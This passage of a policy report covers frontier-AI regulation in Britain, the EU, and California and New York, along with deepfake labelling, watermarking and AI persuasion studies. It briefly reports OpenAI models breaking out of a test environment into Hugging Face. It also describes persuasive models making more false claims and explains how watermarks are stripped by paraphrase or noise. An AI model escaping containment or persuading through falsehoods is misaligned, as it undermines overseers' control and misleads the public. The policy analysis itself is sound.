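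The second and third parts go further than Bletchley and resemble what Kyle's bill would have required of developers in Britain. It is unclear whether they will survive negotiation. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the text had no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

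The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is the main reason to negotiate there. But it works by consensus, so either country could hold out for weaker wording. Both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to very little.

### Whether Britain can afford to wait

Supporters of waiting can argue that AI changes too quickly to legislate yet. If Parliament had written AISI's 2024 tests into law, the law would now require useless tests, whereas the institute could replace them on its own. Parliament could avoid this problem by keeping technical detail out of the statute. It could require developers to give AISI access to a model for a fixed period before its release and let the institute choose the tests.

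Ministers also want investment. In September 2025 US technology companies pledged £31 billion for Britain alongside a technology agreement between the two governments. A licensing system might put such money at risk. A duty to allow tests that the leading developers already allow would add little to their burden, and a company seems very unlikely to move a data centre because of it.

Britain's dependence on US companies is a more serious reason for caution. Anthropic and OpenAI made all the models in the range results above. If they disliked British rules, they could release models later in Britain or not at all, while attackers elsewhere could still use those models against British targets. AISI also needs more than legal access to a model. To test it without its safeguards, AISI needs the developer to supply a special version and help run it. A resentful company could obey the law and still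 make the tests much less informative.

But a company that takes part voluntarily can refuse or withdraw, as the slow start of 2024 suggests. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a voluntary international safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its testing. A developer has most reason to keep testers out when a model looks dangerous or a rival is about to launch, which is when the government most needs to see the model. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test other companies' models but cannot require them to give it access.

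A British law would not fully secure AISI's access to models, because the US government can also block it. The June 2026 directive that barred non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable would, on its face, have covered British testers unless officials made an exception, and a British statute could not have released Anthropic from that order. Only an agreement with Washington could protect AISI's access in that situation, so Burnham has good reason to negotiate one.

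It is a weaker reason to delay a bill in the meantime. If the trend AISI estimated in February continued, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about sixfold during 2027, the year Britain hopes to agree the compact. A short law guaranteeing AISI access to models before release would not conflict with any of the compact's four parts, and Parliament could pass it during the talks.

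## The European Union: duties for models with systemic risk

The European Union has a binding law on frontier models, which Britain has only promised. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began on August 2, 2025. A year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine developers who break them and to have a model taken off the European market. It had announced no fine or recall by early December 2026. The EU had to negotiate for months when it wanted to test Anthropic's Mythos.

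### How models entered a law about uses

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and organised it by what people do with AI. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict rules for high-risk ones, such as sorting job applicants. It would leave most others alone. This approach suits a product with one purpose but fits a model like GPT-4 poorly, because customers can use it to mark essays, screen job applicants and write software, and its developer can't foresee every use.

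The first draft of the AI Act did not cover general-purpose models. A note on the final law, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, links their inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI. The European Parliament backed binding rules in June 2023, but in November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. A compromise in December put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most capable, and left the details to a code of practice.

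The resulting chapter regulates the model itself, regardless of its use. A general-purpose model is one capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act counts a risk from the most capable of these models as systemic if it can spread at scale and significantly affects the EU market, through either the model's reach or harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. In a 2024 question-and-answer document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Commission gave examples including easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models.

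### Which models have systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model will pass this threshold, which the developer usually knows before training starts.

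The developer may argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A company that had trained a large model inefficiently might succeed by showing that the model performed far below the frontier. The burden of proof is on the company, and the classification stands if the Commission finds the argument too weak.

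The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute, or stand-ins for compute such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences
- test results, autonomy, and the tools the model can use
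- its reach, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users.

The list mixes two dangers. A mediocre model with millions of users could spread errors or propaganda widely, while a model like Mythos, which Anthropic offered to a small group of partners, has few users but could do great harm in the wrong hands. Test results, autonomy and tools matter most for the second danger. The European Commission says in its online answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

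### What the developer must do

Article 53 requires the developer of any general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, give businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their model has systemic risk, which the law presumes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to have.

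Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming).
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from developing, releasing or using it.
3. Track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on from attack.

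The article does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. It also does not define "adequate" cybersecurity or the acceptable level of risk, which is why the Code of Practice matters so much.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, after nine months of drafting led by independent experts. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* applies only to models with systemic risk. In a statement on the chapter, the experts who led the work named OpenAI's o3 as one of the models it covered at the time.

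The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These match four of the five government concerns described at the start. The chapter addresses the fifth, theft by rival states, through security measures. A signatory must also look for other systemic risks that its model might pose.

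For each named risk, the developer defines its own tiers, mainly by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities. For cyber offence, a developer could set tier 1 at exploiting a known flaw, tier 2 at taking over a small, weakly defended network, and tier 3 at taking over a hardened one. It would then test the model, add a margin for error in the tests, and judge whether its safeguards make the risk acceptable at the tier the model has reached.

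If the risk is acceptable, the developer may go ahead. If the risk is unacceptable or soon will be, the developer must act, for instance by adding safeguards, limiting access or withholding the model, and then assess the risk again. The Code normally requires outside evaluators to take part, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

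The developer then reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is normally due by release, but the Code sometimes allows a delay of up to 15 business days, so the Office may receive the full reasoning after the model is out. If an incident occurs, a first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

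Because developers set their own tiers, a company under pressure to launch can set the limit just above its new model's level. The Code requires the company to justify its tiers in writing, and the AI Office can challenge them. But a well-organised document does not prove that a model is safe. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the chapter, that any company may copy, but said it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

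Signatories to the Code must also assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles they must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and checking that the system works. The people in these roles need staff, money, information and computing power. These resources could matter as much as the tiers, since a safety team without computing power can't run a serious test.

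### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

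Signatories may use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55 until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. Companies that refuse to sign have the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta, which refused, can therefore choose its own method but must defend it. xAI signed only the chapter containing the heaviest duties for frontier models, so safety testing was not its main objection to the Code.

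### Enforcement since August 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over these models begin |
| August 24, 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties begin for models already on the market before August 2, 2025 |

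The last date gives Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, two more years than a new model had.

The AI Office can now demand documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, with access to the model itself if needed. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request. Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer and make the developer's promises binding.

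Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It is slightly odd that restricting or recalling a model only has to meet the general test that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, a recall without an evaluation would be hard to defend in court, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

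Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, though losing the European market for a leading model would probably do it more harm.

So far the Office has mostly asked questions. In a statement on its enforcement powers, the Commission said it would first use informal "technical compliance dialogues" and turn to formal powers where the dialogues were not enough. Three weeks after the powers took effect, it sent general-purpose model providers a document titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that the request was less simple than its title suggested, and that providers of models with systemic risk received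 extra questions about Article 55. His firm represents such providers, so he saw the process from their side. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

The Commission has also drafted detailed rules for evaluations and fines. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the rules cover how the Commission selects independent experts and what procedural protections companies receive.

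The Office came under pressure almost immediately. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breakout from a company blog post, as Gao Ya (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On September 11 the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for developers to get their advanced models under control and mentioned the power to recall them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly over specific incidents.

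Enforcement requires people who can evaluate models. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They can hire outside experts and start from developers' own tests, but they would struggle to investigate several large companies at once.

### Access to Mythos

Mythos was an early test of European influence over a frontier developer. In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access three months after those partners. Talks over access lasted five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations* (2026).

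On September 10 Regnier said that ENISA was testing the model following "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Britain's AISI, which has no legal powers, had published its results on the earlier Mythos Preview in April. British testers had spent years building a relationship with Anthropic, and in this case the relationship produced results sooner than the EU's law, whose enforcement powers had not yet taken effect.

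Those powers began five weeks before the announcement, so they may have helped to end the talks, but Regnier's statement gives no indication that the Commission had to use them. The US directive of June 12 could also have complicated matters, because as written it would have barred ENISA's European staff.

The case also raises the question of whether the Act covers models before their release. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Yet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could argue that a model it is still testing, or has offered only to partners outside Europe, is not yet covered. The Commission reads the law more broadly. According to its *General FAQ*, using a model internally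 can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or affects people's rights in the EU. Until a court decides, the Commission's authority is clearest over models that Europeans can already use, but a dangerous model may do damage before that point, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act just before enforcement began. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 to simplify the rules, and the Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the main effect of the Omnibus as a delay to the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, now start in December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices start in August 2028.

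The Omnibus did not delay the duties for frontier models or change the 10^25 threshold or the notification procedure. It also strengthened the AI Office, which now supervises many AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model. The Office can therefore examine a chatbot and the model behind it together. Before, national authorities might have had to do part of this work.

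The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also says the Commission should give the Office adequate staff, money and technical resources, including enough permanent experts. But this appears in the preamble and does not change the EU's budget process, so it guarantees no new posts, even though the Office now has more to supervise.

### The dispute over the threshold

One criticism of the 10^25 threshold is that it has become too low. As computing gets cheaper, more developers pass it with models that are far from the frontier. Even in 2023, a run of 10^25 operations would have cost roughly $10 million, based on an estimate of about $100 million for 10^26.

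Better algorithms create the opposite problem. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. If that pace held, abilities that took 10^25 operations when the Act entered into force would take about 1.25 × 10^24 two years later. A model trained with that much compute would fall outside the presumption despite being just as capable. Raising the threshold would exclude more ordinary models from the presumption, but also more of these efficient ones.

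The presumption also leaves out the computation used to answer customers' questions, including any extra used for longer reasoning. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, the count covers computation used to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

Adding that computation to the total would not help much. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 5 × 10^17 operations on an attempt of 2.5 million tokens, the limit AISI set in some of its hacking tests. That is one twenty-millionth of the EU threshold. Ten times as many tokens could turn a failed attack into a successful one while barely changing the total. Regulators need to test what the model can do with a large token budget.

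The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 says the Commission "shall" do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers in the original law, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way. Parliament or the member states' governments can object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. As of late July 2026, the Act still set the threshold at 10^25.

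Designation and rebuttal are partial solutions in the meantime. The Commission can designate a capable model below the compute threshold, and a developer can ask it to exempt a weak model above it. Both require someone to examine the particular model, which is slow with 36 people. The Commission has also looked for measures other than compute. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written for its Joint Research Centre, examines a model's reach. But reach would not have identified Mythos, so for cyberattacks and weapons the Commission would do better to add capability tests after the compute filter, as Heim and Koessler advised.

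### The competitiveness objection

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, including its rules for general-purpose models. They feared that unclear and overlapping rules would make Europe fall behind American and Chinese rivals. A fixed compliance cost also hurts smaller developers more. Mistral, for example, has far less revenue than Google to pay for a safety team.

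The Commission refused to pause the model rules, and there is a good case for that decision. The duties apply to anyone who offers a model in the EU, so they don't put Mistral at a disadvantage there against Google or OpenAI. The heavier duties reach only a few companies, most of them American, which had tested their models and published safety frameworks before the Act required it. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had criticised European regulation, said in September 2025 that the Code had clarified developers' responsibilities. He wanted to pause the rules on high-risk uses, and the Omnibus later did roughly that.

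A stronger version of the objection is that an American company that fears a recall or a large fine may release a model in Europe late or not at all, and European businesses that depend on the model would then lose more than the developer. Mythos is not an example of this, because Anthropic restricted the model outside Europe as well. But the risk grows as European companies come to rely on a few foreign models, and it gives the Commission a reason to negotiate safeguards rather than order a recall, unless the danger is too great.

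## Misinformation: rules on labels and deepfakes

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. Route Fifty's *FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal* (2024) reported that the call urged them to "save" their votes for November. The call was a deepfake, meaning AI-made audio, video or imagery of people saying or doing things they never did. In 2023 and 2024, politicians probably talked about deepfakes more than any other AI danger. The rules that followed mostly apply to the content and the people who publish it, not to the models.

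Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's Democratic rivals, arranged the calls. Within 18 days, the telephone regulator, the FCC (2024), ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts automated calls made without consent. The ruling took effect immediately and gave state attorneys general a new basis for lawsuits. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

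The telephone law was easier to apply because the FCC did not have to decide whether the message was false or whether it had kept anyone from voting. The ruling does not apply to the same recording posted on social media.

### Four approaches

| Rule | Who has to act | What they must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Federal agencies | Study watermarks, then label official content | Revoked in January 2025 |
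| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers and publishers of deepfakes | Add machine-readable marks and visible labels | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
| UK criminal law | Individuals | Not make or share fake intimate images without consent | In force |
| US state election laws | Mostly campaigns and advertisers | Label or withhold some political deepfakes | Laws in 31 states, but a court struck down two in California |

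Biden's order dealt with synthetic content separately from the reporting duties for large models. It directed the Commerce Department to study ways of marking and detecting AI content and then write guidance, so that agencies could label their own material and citizens could recognise genuine government messages. It did not require private companies to watermark anything, though seven of them had promised in July 2023 to develop a system for audio and images. The Trump administration repealed the order, and its 2025 action plan also directed NIST to delete references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk.

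Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, as far as this is technically feasible. A business or public body that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, although an obviously satirical or artistic work needs only a discreet notice. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties apply whatever the size of the model. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market a few extra months to add the machine-readable marks.

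The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, adds detail to these rules. One part covers marking and detection by providers, and the other covers labelling by those who use the systems. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance, much as the separate code for frontier models has.

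Britain has no general labelling duty. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share a fake intimate image of someone without consent, and a 2025 law extended this to making one. The 2023 act also punishes people who knowingly send false information intending to cause real psychological or physical harm. Older election law forbids false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, so a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe could be criminal, while a fake speech about tax policy probably would not be. The US Congress has also found it easier to agree on intimate images than on elections. The Take It Down Act of 2025 bans publishing intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

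### How watermarks and provenance records work, and how they fail

A text watermark is a statistical bias in the choice of words. In the version that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses the previous word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, and then nudges the model towards green words. (Strictly these are tokens, or word fragments.) A reader notices nothing. Anyone with the key can count the green words, and ordinary text should contain about half. For a text of T words with G green ones, the test is:

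z = (G − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

If 140 of 200 words are green, z is 40 ÷ 7.07, or about 5.7, and roughly one unmarked text in 100 million would score that high. If someone then paraphrases the text and destroys the pattern in half of it, the untouched half still has 70 green words, the rewritten half has about 50 by chance, and z falls to 2.8. Roughly one unmarked text in 400 scores that high, so a platform that used 2.8 as its threshold to check a million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 2,500 of them. Detection is less reliable for short texts. Finding 14 green words out of 20 means very little, because about one unmarked text in 17 would have at least that many.

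Image watermarks hide a pattern in tiny changes to the pixels. They can survive cropping and compression, but Zhao and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can remove many of them by adding noise to the picture and having another AI model clean it up. With an open-weight model, the user can often delete the code that adds the mark. Someone can also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to make it look fake.

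Provenance records are meant to show where a file came from. Under C2PA, the main standard, a camera or an AI tool records how it made the file, computes a short digital fingerprint of the contents, and signs both with a secret key. A viewer's software recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. If anyone has altered the file since, the two fingerprints won't match. But a screenshot doesn't carry the record, and many platforms strip it out when users upload a file, so a missing record proves nothing about where the file came from. A valid record shows who signed the file but doesn't establish that the scene in it is true.

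Chatbots are a poor substitute for these tools. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a New York policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

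Labels may have little effect even when they stay attached to the content. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages written by AI and told some of them that AI was the author. Most believed the label, but it did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded them. This finding is a weaker objection to labels on deepfakes, where the question is whether an event happened.

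### Kohls v. Bonta and the free-speech objection

In the United States, courts have been as much of an obstacle as technology. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports that four states prohibit certain political deepfakes and 27 more require some disclosure, while no federal law deals specifically with AI-made political ads. California tried to go furthest in 2024, when it passed AB 2839, which let people sue over deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content when users reported it.

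Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued California. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839. He accepted that deepfakes pose significant risks, but called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024). The law let satirists escape liability by labelling their work, but it required a label so large that it would have filled the screen on Kohls's video.

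Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025, for different reasons. He ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, according to Legal Newsline. That ruling leaves open whether Congress could impose a similar duty. He ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment, finding that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", as quoted in the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that Mendez considered election integrity a compelling interest but thought California could have protected it in a less restrictive way.

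The objection behind these rulings is serious. American law gives its strongest protection to political speech, including exaggeration, mockery and many false statements. Under a deepfake law, judges, platforms or officials must decide during a campaign which attacks on a politician are deceptive, and the politicians who write the law have a stake in those decisions. Platforms facing penalties will tend to delete anything doubtful. The traditional remedy for a false attack is for the candidate to reply.

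Supporters of the laws reply that a rebuttal may come too late. A voter who stays home because of a fake call can't vote the next day, and a candidate can rebut an argument more easily than a realistic recording of an event that never happened. Supporters also point out that disclosure rules still let the speaker publish.

Narrower laws, such as a ban on lying about when and how to vote, would probably do better in court. The *AI Ads Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from July, is fairly narrow. It would make clear that an existing ban on falsely claiming to act for another campaign also covers AI-made content.

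### How well AI persuades people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the most detailed experiments on persuasion. These are the experiments with nearly 77,000 participants that Bengio and colleagues list. Several of the researchers worked at Britain's AISI. British adults rated their agreement with political statements, discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 models, and then rated the statements again. The model argued for a position chosen in advance. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The typical chat lasted nine minutes. On average, the versions tested moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by nearly 12.

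The researchers then compared what made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.6 |
| A hundred times more training compute | 3.2 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o at the same scale | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
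| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into a product. Among models with identical post-training, ten times more compute added the 1.8 points that Bengio and colleagues cite, slightly more than the average for all models in the table. One update to GPT-4o increased its persuasiveness more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. The fourth method in the table used a second model trained to predict which reply would change someone's mind. This method raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

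Persuasive models also made more false claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Models persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims, and accuracy fell as the number grew. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling a model to invent information made it no more convincing.

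A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and over a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI can also beat skilled human persuaders. But these participants were paid, and few undecided voters will choose to spend nine minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot.

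### What happened in elections

Audits of the 2024 elections found much less AI disinformation than politicians had feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Viral cases are the easiest to find, however, so these counts are poor evidence of what circulated in private messages.

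AI-made political ads cost about $50,000 in the 2024 US election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). For the 2026 midterms, the total reached $187 million, and Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Both totals are probably too low, because nobody can spot every use of AI.

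Disclosure became less common as the ads spread. In May, 48% of the ads that researchers had identified carried an AI disclaimer, according to *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. By September, the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported that 69% had no disclaimer. Georgia doesn't require one, and a series of ads there that showed Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments didn't mention AI. A Michigan ad disclosed its use of AI aloud and in writing, but still showed a Senate candidate playing an invented board game with a "Death to America" card.

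The ads do not appear to have had much effect on the results. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that they failed to sway voters, and James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. But one win is weak evidence, and a strong year for Democrats could have hidden a small effect from ads that mostly attacked them.

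### Why the rules cover content, with one exception

A deepfake does its harm when people see it, so a regulator can act against whoever publishes it. The first visible sign of a cyberattack or a biological weapon may be the damage itself, so governments would rather stop the model from helping at all. Dangerous hacking ability is also confined to a few advanced models, whereas many cheap ones can fake a voice. Testing a model can't show whether a fake is unlawful, because the same imitation of a politician may be satire on a comedy show and fraud in a phone call.

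The EU's code for frontier models lists harmful manipulation as one of the four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The risk is that a model could use persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. A developer could test for this much as Hackenburg and colleagues did, and define its risk tiers by how many points opinion shifts. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers tracked under its own safety framework in April 2025, but it signed the code three months later and so has to assess the risk in Europe.

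The experiments suggest that the EU's compute threshold is a poor fit for this risk. Hackenburg and colleagues put the training compute of the small Llama model at about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirteenth of the threshold, so a propagandist could use a model that the code's duties don't cover. The duties make more sense for chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, because an update to post-training could change what all those users hear about politics.

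## State laws in California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in the summer of 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. On September 29, 2025, he signed a milder law, SB 53, and New York followed with the RAISE Act that December. Both states require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The federal government had started trying to override state AI laws before either governor signed.

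### SB 1047 and the duty of care

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) in February 2024. It would have covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would also have become responsible for the result if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. A state agency could have changed the operation thresholds from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, rising with inflation. As computing got cheaper, a startup could therefore have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model without falling under the law.

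The bill targeted "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage. It required developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such harm. This resembles the ordinary test for negligence, in which a court asks how careful a sensible company would have been. The court could consider the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' plans. A developer that fully followed its own plan could therefore still lose the case if the plan was poor.

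Before training began, the developer needed that plan, protection against theft, and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. Cloud companies needed a similar ability to shut down customers with enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the developer judged the risk itself and needed nobody's approval. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

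If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order against the developer.

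### The veto and the reply to it

OpenAI opposed the bill and said such rules should come from the federal government. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls unusual.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom also objected that the bill put strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

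Wiener replied that the veto left companies building a very powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* attacked regulating uses of AI instead of the models themselves. If a company builds a dangerous system and then tells people what they may not do with it, he argued, nobody can enforce those limits on the users, let alone on the system.

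The bill's supporters have the stronger argument. Newsom was right that compute is a rough measure, but the natural way to cover small models is to add a test of capability, and the veto left both small and large models uncovered. The setting in which a model is used also doesn't matter much for the harms in the bill, since a general chatbot answering questions at home could help someone make a weapon. The law Newsom signed a year later uses the same 10^26 threshold.

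### SB 53

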